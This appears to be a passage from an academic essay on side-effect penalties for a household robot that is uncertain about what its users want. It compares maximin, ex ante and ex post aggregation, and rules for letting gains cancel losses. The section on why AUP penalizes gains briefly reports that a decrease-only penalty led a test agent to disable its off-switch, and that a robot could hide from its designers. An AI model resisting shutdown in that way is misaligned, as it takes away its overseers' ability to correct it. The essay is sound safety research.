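An α of 0 is a plain average and an α of 1 is the worst-case rule. The average α was well above 0 in both tasks and didn't differ significantly between them. A brain-imaging experiment with 24 people gave the same result. Participants focused less on the worst payoff when they chose for the stranger. Fede, Jefferson and Romines (2026), in *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, found that their 38 participants risked other people's money more readily than their own, although in half of those trials the participant would have kept the winnings.

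Deciding on another person's behalf therefore doesn't seem to make people more cautious. If so, the extra concern for the worst-off in Kameda's experiment probably came from having several recipients whose interests conflicted. This comparison is indirect, because the experiments differed in more than the number of recipients. But it fits the view that people treat one stranger's possible outcomes much like their own and apply a somewhat stricter rule when combining outcomes across different strangers.

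Other experiments give rough figures for how strict people are. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, third parties rejected the division with the largest total 73.2% of the time on average, and concern for the lowest payoff explained their choices better than concern for the spread of payoffs. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, participants could assign harm to one person or a larger total to a group. They chose to harm the group 59% of the time, a clear but far from universal preference for protecting the individual, and on average assigned the group about 68 seconds more harm than the individual. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), whose work is aimed partly at assistive robots, likewise found that maximin best describes how people choose for several others with different preferences.

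These results suggest that a single plain average would seem unfair to many of the people it affects, and that a maximin penalty would seem too strict to a large minority. They don't establish which rule is right.

### When the uncertainty is about what someone wants

In the philosophers' cases, nobody knows what will happen to Albert's eyes. Ana, however, already knows whether she wants to sell the vase, and only the robot is uncertain. Because of this difference, not every step of the argument applies to her case.

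The point about competing claims still applies in full. Ana is one person, so no claims compete when the robot weighs one of her possible goals against another. Ben is a second person, whatever the robot believes, so imposing a loss on him for Ana's benefit needs the same justification as before. Those who accept the shift therefore have the same reason to treat Ben's loss more strictly than a loss under one of Ana's possible goals.

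The robot can offer Ana a weaker justification afterwards than the stranger can offer Albert. Albert might sensibly have taken the gamble himself, but if Ana wanted to sell, she would never have accepted Plan G, because she would have known that she would lose 10. The robot can still tell her that Plan G was the best choice for her on the evidence it had. But it could have collected more evidence by asking her, and she may reasonably want to know why it didn't.

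The scale of the losses doesn't carry over from Albert's case to Ana's. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey suggest that Albert's utilities could come from the choices an ideally rational guardian would make for his sake, which would show how much risk to his sight is worth running. No comparable choice fixes how bad a ruined sale would be for an Ana who wants to sell, relative to a spoiled bouquet for an Ana who wants flowers. Neither Ana has to compare those losses, but the designer does, and the task is more like comparing Ana with Ben than like anything Albert's guardian does. Harsanyi's first premise leaves the same gap because it gives Ana one utility function, whereas the robot has a list of them.

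Autonomy becomes more important because Ana has preferences that the robot could find out. Otsuka and Voorhoeve could set autonomy aside because their child had no informed preferences. If the robot averages over guesses about Ana's preferences, it isn't deferring to her. If it can't reach her, Parfit offers some support for caution even when combining one person's possible goals. He discusses an unconscious patient whose wishes the doctors don't know, and says it may be wrong to take risks on someone's behalf that the person could rationally have chosen to take. On that view, the rule within one person should also be stricter than a plain average, which makes it less different from the rule for combining people.

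It narrows further when the same robot works in many homes. Suppose the probability of 0.05 comes from a survey in which one owner in twenty wanted to sell. In a thousand houses, Plan G leaves about 950 owners 2 points better off than Plan H would, and about 50 owners 6 points worse off. Each robot's choice may look like a gamble on behalf of one person, but the manufacturer knows that some customers will lose so that others can gain. Those fifty people have claims that compete with everyone else's, and a designer who wants a stricter rule between people has to explain why that rule doesn't protect them. The problem doesn't arise if the 0.05 reflects doubt about something that all the owners share, such as whether scratches lower the price of this kind of vase. Then either every seller is safe under Plan G or every seller loses, and a survey of what owners want wouldn't show which.

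## Deciding whether to average over goals before or after comparing people

A designer who averages over each bystander's possible goals, but uses a stricter rule between bystanders, has to decide which step comes first. In the goals-first order, the robot averages each person's loss over her possible goals, then compares the people. In the people-first order, it compares the people under each possible combination of everyone's goals, then averages the results. Economists call goals-first rules *ex ante* and people-first rules *ex post*, because they compare people before and after the uncertainty resolves, respectively.

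With the worst-case rule between people, the two scores are

goals-first: maxᵢ Σ_g P(g) · Lᵢ(gᵢ)

people-first: Σ_g P(g) · maxᵢ Lᵢ(gᵢ)

Here g assigns one possible goal to every bystander, P(g) is the probability that the whole assignment is right, and Lᵢ(gᵢ) is the loss of bystander i if her goal is gᵢ. The untested formula in the preprint by Alamdari and colleagues is a goals-first rule because it takes the smallest of the agents' expected values. Mongin and Pivato (2021) compare the same two orders for incomes in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*. When scores measure losses, a plan's people-first score is never lower than its goals-first score, because the largest loss under each assignment is at least as large as any particular person's loss.

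### The kettle

Suppose Ana and Ben are at home, and the robot thinks each has a 50% chance of wanting the kettle this afternoon. Under Plan C, the robot takes the kettle away, so anyone who wants it loses 8 points and nobody else loses any. Under Plan D, it stacks boxes in the kitchen doorway, and each housemate loses 5 points for certain. Goals-first scores Plan C at 4 and Plan D at 5, so the robot takes the kettle.

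The people-first score of Plan C depends on how the housemates' wants are linked:

| Link between their wants | Neither wants the kettle | Exactly one does | Both do | People-first score of Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one wants it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 6 |
| They always agree | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 4 |

Plan D scores 5 in every row, so a people-first robot picks Plan C only in the last row. If q is the probability that both want the kettle, Plan C scores 8(1 − q), which drops below 5 when q passes 0.375, meaning the housemates agree more than three quarters of the time. A designer who adds up losses can ignore all this, because the summed expected losses are 8 for Plan C and 10 for Plan D in either order and in every row.

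People-first therefore requires the joint distribution of everyone's goals, which separate models of each person don't provide. Even perfect models of Ana and Ben are consistent with any q between 0 and one half. For five housemates with four possible goals each, separate models contain 15 independent probabilities and the joint distribution contains 1,023. Independence is a poor assumption because people who live together share mealtimes and weather. The robot's guesses about different people are also correlated when it doesn't know a fact that affects them all. If it doesn't know whether the house has run out of coffee, learning that Ana wants tea should make it more confident that Ben does too.

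Without the joint distribution, the designer can still work out a range for the score, from the largest expected loss to the sum of the expected losses. For Plan C, that range is 4 to 8. Plan D's score of 5 falls inside it, so the range doesn't show which plan scores lower, but it would if each person lost 3 under Plan D. *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) takes an intermediate approach, adding a quadratic term for correlations between people to a measure based on average allocations. This lets the measure favour what Chew and Sagi call "shared destiny".

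The gap between the two orders grows with the number of people. Suppose twenty residents each want the kettle with probability 0.05, independently. Goals-first scores Plan C at 0.4. People-first scores it at about 5.1, because there is a 64% chance that at least one resident wants the kettle. As the number of residents grows, the people-first score approaches 8, the worst case in the entire pooled list. Mongin and Pivato consider using that worst case too crude when probabilities are available, but a designer who applies maximin across many people before averaging over goals will get nearly the same score.

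Mongin and Pivato also show that the choice of order is hard to avoid. Suppose a ranking of plans is continuous and counts every gain to anyone as an improvement. Suppose it also judges each person's prospects by one common standard, whatever happens to the others, and judges the distribution in each state by one common standard, whatever would have happened in other states. They prove that such a ranking must be a weighted sum of expected values.

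### Diamond's coin and Myerson's timing

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi compares two policies for two people, A and B. The first gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0 however a coin lands. The second gives 1 to A and 0 to B on heads, and the reverse on tails. Harsanyi's sum is 1 for both policies. Diamond thought the second was better because it gives B a "fair shake", and concluded that someone who judges for society need not obey expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare this to a later example from Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than choose which child gets it.

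Harsanyi replied that a social judge should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, but Amartya Sen pointed out that Diamond was disputing what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a further lottery adds no fairness, because A and B had already taken part in a "great lottery of life" that decided who would be whom. This will not comfort B, who can't remember taking part.

Goals-first scoring matches Diamond's view that tossing a coin is better than always choosing the same person. If the robot must take a kettle from one of two tea drinkers, tossing a coin gives each an expected loss of 4, while always taking Ana's gives her an expected loss of 8. People-first scoring gives both policies an 8, since one person loses 8 either way. Mongin and Pivato note that this indifference doesn't depend on adding up utilities. It follows if the judge treats the two people symmetrically and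 is indifferent between two policies whose results are equally good however the coin lands. So people who care about equality disagree with each other about Diamond's example, as well as with Harsanyi.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asks which rules are sensitive to when the choice is made. His theorems concern rules that pick one allocation of utilities from a feasible set and never pick an allocation if another would be better for everyone. Such a rule must be utilitarian if it is linear, meaning that choosing before the uncertainty resolves gives everyone the same expected utility as choosing afterwards. Concavity is a weaker condition, which requires only that choosing early leaves nobody with a lower expected utility than waiting. A concave rule of this kind must be either utilitarian or egalitarian if removing unchosen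 options never changes its choice.

Suppose the robot knows that exactly one housemate wants the kettle, but not which one. If it chooses now by the goals-first rule, it picks Plan C, and each housemate has an expected loss of 4. If it waits until it knows who wants the kettle, Plan C scores 8 and Plan D scores 5, so it picks Plan D and each housemate loses 5. The egalitarian robot's choice therefore depends on when it chooses, and both housemates do better in expectation if it chooses early.

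A goals-first robot that recalculates its penalty after every answer has an expected penalty of 4 if it asks nothing and 5 if it asks who wants the kettle, so it has a reason not to ask. This is worse than applying the worst-case rule to Ana's own possible goals, which leaves the robot indifferent to asking. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) mentions a proposal by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal to compute expected utilities once, at the relevant time, and keep the result. That seems right for a coin toss, since nobody who loses a fair toss can demand another. But a robot that followed the proposal would take the kettle even after learning that Ana wants it, because it didn't know that when it computed the penalty.

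### Mixing the two orders

In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) wanted a measure that counts both unequal prospects and unequal results. Their argument uses three policies, restated below as losses. Outcomes joined by "or" are equally likely.

| What the plan does | Goals-first | People-first | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose 8, or neither does | 4 | 4 | 4 |
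| Ana alone loses 8, or Ben alone does | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana loses 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Someone who cares about equality might well prefer the top plan to the middle one, because it treats the housemates alike whatever happens, and the middle one to the bottom one, because it doesn't single out Ana. Goals-first scores the top two plans equally and people-first scores the bottom two equally, but averaging the goals-first and people-first scores separates all three. Ben-Porath and his co-authors place such averages in a wider family called min-of-means. A min-of-means rule uses several sets of weights, each spread over every combination of person and state, and scores a policy by whichever set gives it the worst score. They show that this family includes averages of two quantities based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality: the expected Gini and the Gini of people's expected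 incomes.

Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, derive a similar conclusion from axioms. They require a ranking of policies to be complete and continuous, to place a policy higher if it gives everyone a higher income in every state, and to stay the same if all incomes double. A policy that does better both in every state and for every person must also rank higher. When each income is the product of a personal factor and a factor common to everyone, a better common factor must make the policy better. They prove that any such ranking has a score strictly between the goals-first and people-first scores whenever those two differ. Mongin and Pivato recommend a fixed mixture of the two scores for maximin in particular.

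Fleurbaey objects that a mixture combines the drawbacks of both orders. Suppose again that exactly one housemate wants the kettle. If goals-first has more than three quarters of the weight, the mixture picks Plan C, although the robot would reject that plan if it knew either housemate's goal. If goals-first has less weight than that, the mixture picks Plan D, although both housemates have a lower expected loss under Plan C. No mixture can avoid both results, because the two demands contradict each other here. A more serious practical problem is that the designer probably has no independent argument for any particular weight. With independent goals, an equal mixture scores both plans at 5, so the choice between them depends on that weight.

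### Judging by final outcomes

Fleurbaey argues against goals-first rules with the example of a change in the climate. In one scenario, the far north and south gain while the tropics suffer, and in the other, the reverse happens. In both, the final distribution is much worse than it would have been without the change. But if nobody knows which scenario is coming, everyone's expected utility may be no lower than before, and the change then counts as harmless under a goals-first rule.

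He proposes three requirements:

1. If a prospect has a better result than another in every state, it is better.
2. If everyone faces the same risk and ends up equal in every state, the prospect with the higher expected utility for all of them is better.
3. If there is no risk, a result that is better for everyone is better.

Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts these must rank prospects by the expected value of the *equally distributed equivalent* whenever those expected values differ. A distribution's equivalent is the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. If the judge looks only at the worst-off person, the equivalent is that person's utility, which gives the people-first formula. If the judge doesn't mind inequality, the equivalent is the average, which gives Harsanyi's sum.

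The theorem is useful for penalties milder than maximin. Suppose a designer squares every loss and averages the squares. If the housemates always agree about the kettle, Plan C scores 32 and Plan D scores 25, so the robot blocks the doorway. That breaks the second requirement, because both plans treat the housemates equally and Plan C has the lower expected loss for each. The designer can fix this by taking the square root of the average square in each state before averaging over states. Plan C then scores 4 if the housemates always agree, about 4.8 if their goals are independent, and about 5.7 if exactly one of them wants the kettle. Plan D scores 5 in all three cases, so the robot picks it only in the last, where Plan C is certain to hurt one housemate and spare the other.

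Diamond's supporters will say that this ignores the value of a fair lottery. Fleurbaey replies that if A having 4 and B having 0 is better after a fair coin toss than without one, the figures 4 and 0 leave something out. B's utility should include the value of having had a chance, and the people-first calculation will then count it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, make the argument in terms of what people could justify to one another. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger gives them both the same medicine, and she has two to choose from. The safe one leaves each boy at a utility of 0.8. The risky one leaves one boy at 1 and the other at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one who does badly. The risky medicine gives each boy a higher expected utility, 0.825. But the stranger knows that if she learned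 which boy would do badly, she would choose the safe medicine for his sake, whichever boy it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore choose it now. A guardian who favours the risky medicine on Adam's behalf does so only because he doesn't know how it will turn out.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that the argument applies only when the stranger can predict what she would choose with full information, so it doesn't apply if there is only one child or if the children's fates are perfectly correlated. The same limit applies to the kettle. If exactly one housemate wants it, a people-first robot would choose Plan D whatever it learned, so the argument fully applies. If the housemates' goals are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that neither wants the kettle and Plan C is harmless. The robot then prefers Plan D only by weighing the possible cases against each other,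 and someone who accepts the argument about Adam and Bill could still disagree about the weights.

People-first also makes the robot's choice depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose only Ana might want the kettle, and only she would lose 5 from the boxes. Without Ben, Plan C scores 4 and Plan D scores 5. Now suppose Ben will lose 5 whatever the robot does. Plan C's worst loss is then either 5 or 8, for a score of 6.5, while Plan D stays at 5, so the robot switches to Plan D. Nothing has changed for Ana, and Ben has no stake in the decision. In Fleurbaey's version of the problem, the people who face no risk are the dead, and it seems odd to consult the welfare of past generations before deciding what risks the living should take. To avoid this, a designer could require the rule to also approve whenever a subgroup faces an equal risk that raises all its members' expected utilities,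 and everyone else's utility is certain and unaffected. Fleurbaey proves that the rule then has to be a weighted sum. A designer can instead reduce the problem by listing only the bystanders whose losses differ between plans, but then a plan's score depends on which alternatives the robot is considering.

### Whether ignorance gives anyone a fair chance

While Diamond's coin is in the air, B may still win, but the kettle case has no such chance event. If Ana is the one who wants the kettle, she has wanted it all along, and she was always going to lose 8 under Plan C. The probability of one half describes what the robot knows about her.

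Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, makes an argument about people who may never exist that also applies here. He considers someone whose prospects look worse than another person's only because of what the chooser knows. The chooser could make the prospects more equal by learning more, without changing what happens to anybody. Nebel holds that this would not make the outcome better, so the inequality gives nobody a reasonable complaint. By the same reasoning, Ana gains nothing she could value from equal prospects that would become unequal as soon as the robot asked a question.

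A defender of goals-first might point to a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. Most people would accept that toss as fair although the result is fixed, seemingly because nobody involved could see the coin or steer the result. The robot's ignorance can make its choice partly fair in the same way, since a robot that doesn't know who wants the kettle can't have chosen Plan C in order to hurt Ana. But Ana knows what she wants, so she would be accepting a toss that she has already seen herself lose. The comparison works better if she hasn't yet decided whether she wants tea, because then the robot's probability may describe a real chance. A designer who values fair lotteries can also have the robot toss a coin when both housemates want their kettles and the robot needs one.

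Goals-first has a further problem, which is that a person's prospects can depend on how the chooser refers to that person (Mahtani 2017, *The ex ante pareto principle*). *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* illustrates this with a doctor who has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, and half a dose is worth 4. Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is late, but the doctor doesn't know which of them is Alice. If she gives the full dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected benefit of 5, which is better for both than splitting it. Under the names Smith and Jones, the same policy gives Smith 10 and Jones nothing.

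Suppose that exactly one housemate wants the kettle. The housemates can then also be called "whoever wants the kettle" and "the other one". Under these names, Plan C has expected losses of 8 and 0, so goals-first scores it at 8 instead of 4, and the robot picks Plan D. The people-first score is 8 under either pair of names. The paper on Frege's puzzle suggests that a policy should count as better for everyone only if it is better under every set of names that the chooser knows to cover each person exactly once. Plan C fails that test, so it would not count as better for both housemates.

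The strictest choice of names turns goals-first into people-first. "Whoever loses most under this plan" is a name, given some way of breaking ties, and its expected loss is exactly the people-first score. No other name can have a higher expected loss. A designer who prefers goals-first therefore has to explain why "Ana" and "Ben" are the right names. Mahtani, in *Names that contain multitudes*, recommends that policymakers ask themselves this kind of question before they decide. For housemates, the designer can answer that Ana is a continuing person whom the robot can ask and apologise to. That answer is weaker when the robot's list contains only "resident 1" and "resident 2".

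### When the robot doesn't know who will turn up

The people-first order has a weakness too. Suppose only one housemate is coming home tonight, and the robot thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely. It knows that Ana would want the kettle and Ben wouldn't. Under Plan C, Ana would lose 8 if she came home and Ben would lose nothing if he did. Under Plan D, whoever came home would lose 5. Only one person can lose anything in each case, so there is no one to compare them with. The people-first order averages 8 and 0 to give Plan C a score of 4, which is lower than Plan D's 5, so the robot chooses Plan C and takes the kettle.

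The robot would make the same calculation for a single visitor with two equally likely goals, so people-first treats the two people as one, as a pooled list would. Goals-first keeps them separate if the robot calculates each person's expected loss assuming she comes. Ana's expected loss is then 8 under Plan C and 5 under Plan D, so the robot picks Plan D. Goals-first is the stricter order here. The mail-room experiment raised the same problem, because the robot didn't know which of five agents would want a package.

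In Nebel's main example, which has this structure, either Ann or Bob will come into existence, with equal chances. One option gives whoever exists a well-being of 49. The other gives Ann 0 if she exists, or Bob slightly more than 98 if he does. If Ann were certain to exist and faced both possible outcomes herself, a well-wisher could justify the gamble to her as a good bet. Since the outcomes belong to different people, the gamble seems to sacrifice Ann for Bob, even though they will never both exist. Any rule that scores each outcome without regard to who is in it, and then averages the scores, gives the same verdict in both cases.

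In 2016, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey proposed to capture the difference by giving each person credit for her prospects as well as her result. The credit for prospects depends on her expected well-being if she exists, and each extra point of it counts for less. Nebel shows that this can go badly wrong. In his example, if a doctor does nothing, the child born will be either Cat, with a well-being of 1, or Dan, with 81. If the doctor intervenes, the child will be Cat in both cases, with a well-being of 0 in the first and 80 in the second. Intervening makes the resulting life worse in both cases, but it gives Cat much better prospects. If the first case has a 55% chance and the credit for prospects is the square root of expected well-being, intervening scores 42 under the rule and doing nothing scores 41.6.

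Nebel replaces the credit with complaints. A person has a complaint if some other choice would have left her better off and the actual choice wasn't the best for her in expectation, assuming that she exists. Her complaint is stronger the more she lost by the choice and the worse off she is. The right choice is the one with the weakest complaints after discounting them by the probability that they arise.

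To use this for visitors, the designer can replace "exists" with "comes". Ben exists even if he stays out, but then he loses nothing and has no complaint. Against Plan C, Ana can complain that she lost 8 instead of 5. Against Plan D, Ben can complain that he lost 5 instead of nothing. If the designer counts only the points at stake, Ben's complaint is stronger, 5 to 3, and the robot takes the kettle. If the designer measures each complaint by the difference in squared losses, to give priority to those who lose more, Ana's is stronger, 39 to 25, and the robot blocks the doorway. If a single visitor might have either goal, she has no complaint against Plan C, because it was the better bet for her. The robot then takes the kettle under both measures.

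Nebel's rule is harder to accept when both housemates are at home and exactly one wants the kettle. Plan C has the lower expected loss for each of them, so neither can complain about it, and the robot takes the kettle even though it knows that one of them will lose 8. Nebel acknowledges that his view gives no reason to help the worse off if doing so raises nobody's expected well-being, and he is inclined to accept this. Fleurbaey's requirements rule it out. Fleurbaey's position is stronger for a robot than for a stranger with a risky medicine, because the robot is only guessing at something the housemates already know. A designer could follow Fleurbaey when she knows who is affected and use complaints when she doesn't, but neither author has worked out a rule that does both.

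## Deciding which gains may cancel which losses

Plans C and D could only hurt the housemates, so the robot never had to decide what to do about gains. But many ordinary actions make one goal easier and another harder. Suppose the robot rearranges the kitchen to get counter space for its own task. This puts the mixer and the flour within easy reach, which raises the attainable value of baking by 6. It also puts the coffee machine on a high shelf, which lowers the attainable value of making coffee by 4. The list holds only these two entries, weighted equally.

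| Rule | What happens to the gain | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change (AUP) | It counts as impact, like the loss | (6 + 4) / 2 | 5 |
| Per-entry losses | The robot discards it, then averages | (0 + 4) / 2 | 2 |
| Net losses | The robot averages, then discards any net gain | (−6 + 4) / 2 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |

Without a cut-off, the penalty would be −1, which is a bonus. The robot would then have a reason to rearrange kitchens even when its task didn't require it, so the designer has to stop gains from earning credit at some point.

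Published penalties usually do this before they combine anything. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a general form that covers both AUP and their own measure, relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach:

Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

Here s′ is the baseline state, s is the state after the agent acts, and x runs over the goals on the list. AUP uses f(d) = |d|. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), which is zero for a gain. Either function works with either measure, but f is applied to each goal before summing, so a gain in one goal never offsets a loss in another. Tong and colleagues' side-effect term also averages only the negative changes.

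The losses-only version of the considerate reward also penalizes losses entry by entry, though its stated aim could be read as applying to the list as a whole. Alamdari and colleagues want the robot to lose reward when it decreases "the expected future return" and to gain nothing when it increases that return. In the kitchen example, the expected return over the whole list rises by 1, but their formula still subtracts 2.

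### Why AUP penalizes gains

Turner and colleagues concede that the absolute value looks odd at first, since nobody minds if the robot gets better at the correct goal. They use it because a robot can't achieve anything once its designers have shut it down, so a robot that hides from them raises nearly all its auxiliary values above the baseline. A penalty on losses alone misses this. In their tests, the version of AUP that penalized only decreases disabled the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result in 2018 when they tested decrease-only penalties measured against a baseline in which the agent never acted.

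That argument is about the robot's own abilities. If the entries instead measure what Ana can do, an absolute penalty penalizes the robot for making it easier for her to bake. It can also make the robot undo a good deed. In the 2018 conveyor-belt test, every absolute penalty with the never-acted baseline led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. A decrease-only version that ignored travel time left the vase safe, because the agent could still have put it back at any moment and so no state had become unreachable. A designer who worries about the off-switch can keep an absolute penalty on changes in the robot's own abilities and add a separate penalty that counts only the bystanders' losses.

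### A default for one person and for several

If Ana might want either to bake or to drink coffee, the rearrangement is a gamble on her behalf. She has an equal chance of gaining 6 or losing 4, so her expected gain is 1. If instead Ana bakes and Ben drinks coffee, Ana gains 6 and Ben loses 4 for certain, and her gain doesn't compensate him.

This suggests letting gains and losses offset within each person, discarding whatever net gain remains for that person, and only then combining people:

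Nᵢ = max( 0, Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · Lᵢⱼ )

penalty = A( N₁, N₂, … )

Lᵢⱼ is person i's loss under goal j, which is negative for a gain, and A is the rule for combining across people. If A is an average, the penalty is 0 when both entries are Ana's and 2 when one is Ben's.

Pooling everyone's goals into one list did no harm when both rules were averages, because the robot discarded nothing. The cut-off between the two steps changes that result. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want baking or coffee, and Ben certainly wants coffee. Ana's net loss is 0 and Ben's is 4, so the default penalty is 2. The pooled list has weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Discarding gains entry by entry gives 3, and averaging the whole list first gives 1.5. A robot can't calculate the default penalty of 2 from the pooled list alone, because the list doesn't show that the gain of 6 may cancel Ana's loss but not Ben's.

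How much the cut-off matters depends on the aggregation rule A. Under maximin, one person's gain can't hide another's loss even without the cut-off. The cut-off is essential if A squares each person's loss, because a gain of 6, recorded as a loss of −6, would become a penalty of 36, and the robot would treat a large gain as a disaster. The default also doesn't commit the designer to summing across people. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) states that summing the harms to individuals, weighted by their probabilities, is not always appropriate. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show that summing each individual's expected harm can give counterintuitive answers, and they turn to decision theory for alternatives.

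The default commits the designer to the goals-first order. A people-first robot compares people before it averages over goals, so it would have to discard gains goal by goal. Ana alone would then score 0 if she wants to bake and 4 if she wants coffee, for an average of 2. Someone who accepts Fleurbaey's case for the people-first order therefore can't simply adopt this default as well.

### The case for discarding gains goal by goal

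Offsetting losses under one possible goal with gains under another is only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to those goals. Ana has only one actual goal. If it is coffee, she has lost 4, and the gain of 6 is for a goal she doesn't have. Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating people's actual goals, citing arguments that these goals change and are non-identifiable, meaning the available evidence can't single them out. Alamdari and colleagues list an inaccurate distribution over value functions as a limitation of their method, because it could lead the robot to do real harm.

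Let p be the probability that Ana wants coffee. Her expected gain from the rearranged kitchen is 6 − 10p, so a penalty on net losses doesn't penalize the robot for rearranging it whenever p is below 0.6.

| Probability of coffee | Per-entry penalty | Net penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

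The difference acts as a safety margin. It is widest at 0.6, where a small error in p decides whether Ana comes out ahead, which is a point in favour of the per-entry rule.

Far-fetched goals make the problem worse. A gain of 400 on a goal with a probability of 0.01 is enough to cancel a loss of 4 on a goal with a probability of 0.99, whereas the per-entry rule scores the same case at 3.96. If gains can cancel losses this way, a robot that searches through thousands of plans will tend to find such cases, because plans with exaggerated gains appear to carry no penalty.

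### What the margin costs

The margin doesn't shrink as the robot learns more. If Ana always tosses a coin to choose between baking and coffee, p is exactly 0.5, and the robot still receives a penalty of 2 for a change that is good for her on average.

The per-entry rule, which doesn't let gains on some goals cancel losses on others, also penalizes harmless reorganization. Suppose Ana might want any one of a hundred things from the kitchen, all equally likely, and the robot swaps the contents of two cupboards. Fifty things become 1 point easier to get and fifty become 1 point harder, so the net penalty is 0 and the per-entry penalty is 0.5. Smashing a vase that matters to only one of the hundred goals, at a loss of 10, has a penalty of 0.1 under either rule. If the robot had to do one or the other, it would smash the vase to minimize the per-entry penalty. Turner and colleagues found a similar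 problem when penalizing absolute change. At low discount factors, the auxiliary values depended so heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a substantial penalty.

A designer can protect against inaccurate probabilities without raising the penalty in every case. She can take the range of probabilities she considers plausible, as with Plans G and H, and base the penalty on the worst net loss in that range. The penalty is 0 if p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, but 1 if p could be as high as 0.7, so the safety margin grows with her uncertainty. To limit the effect of far-fetched goals, she can put every attainable value on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a goal with a probability of 0.01 never offsets more than 0.01.

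A penalty could also give partial credit for gains, with each point of gain canceling κ points of loss. The penalty in the kitchen example is then (4 − 6κ)/2. Setting κ to −1 gives absolute change, 0 gives per-entry losses, and 1 gives net losses once the robot discards the remaining gain. The penalty reaches 0 when κ is two thirds. It is hard to justify any particular value of κ.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the gains and adds a separate penalty for harm. Its score is the expected outcome minus β times the harm rate, which reflects how often an action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would. One motivating case is surgery for early-stage patients, some of whom suffer complications that leave them with a worse quality of life than a less invasive treatment would. In the kitchen, the score is 1 − β/2, so the robot goes ahead if β is below 2. The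 harm rate ignores the size of each loss, so a plan with a gain of 42 and a loss of 40 would get the same score.

For one person, letting gains under some possible goals cancel losses under others, over a range of probabilities for those goals, seems the better default. The per-entry rule makes more sense when the designer has a list of goals but little idea how likely they are.

### The same choice, task by task

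The baseline in the future-task method belongs to the per-entry camp, although the method rewards the agent instead of penalizing it. The credit that Krakovna and colleagues give for each task already contains a per-entry cut-off:

min( V(s), V(s′) ) = V(s′) − max( 0, V(s′) − V(s) )

The robot can't change V(s′), so the credit equals a constant minus the loss on that task. Suppose baking supplies go from ten steps away to four, while the coffee machine goes from two steps away to six. With γ at 0.9, the value of baking rises from 0.35 to 0.66 and the value of coffee falls from 0.81 to 0.53. The total rises slightly, from 1.16 to 1.19, but the robot's credit drops to 0.88.

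The baseline was meant to stop the robot from taking the diner's sushi, and comparing totals would partly achieve this. If the robot received the smaller of the two *totals*, following the default policy would still earn the most credit possible, so a robot with no task would leave the sushi alone. But once its task had lowered the total, for example by breaking a vase, the robot could take the sushi to bring the total back up. Both papers by Krakovna and her co-authors make a related point about empowerment. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would not penalize the agent for destroying the vase.

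That example is persuasive partly because the sushi and the vase seem to belong to different people, but the worry also applies to Ana alone. A robot that has damaged something of hers could do her unrequested favours until its penalty disappears. A stepwise baseline mostly prevents this, because the robot is penalised for the damage at the step when it happens, and later gains cannot cancel that penalty.

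The same question arises when outcomes depend on chance. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the robot not to interfere in those cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90%. If the penalty compared only averages, a robot could always protect the vase from the visitor, then break it itself 10% of the time, and incur no penalty. They would prefer to compare the robot's effect with what would have happened on that particular occasion, but they are unsure how to do this outside a simulation.

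Medicine mostly uses averages. As *Counterfactual harm* (2022) explains, researchers often describe a drug's harms by comparing the rate of a bad outcome among treated patients with the rate in a control group. If the drug causes the outcome in five patients out of a hundred and prevents it in five others, the two rates are equal and the drug appears harmless, even though the benefit went to different people from those it harmed.

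### When one person's gain could count for another

Ben's loss is easier to accept if someone compensates him for it. If the robot promises to bring the coffee machine down every morning and does, the attainable value of coffee hardly falls. The default already counts this compensation, because the benefit appears among Ben's own entries. It excludes only compensation that Ana could give but doesn't.

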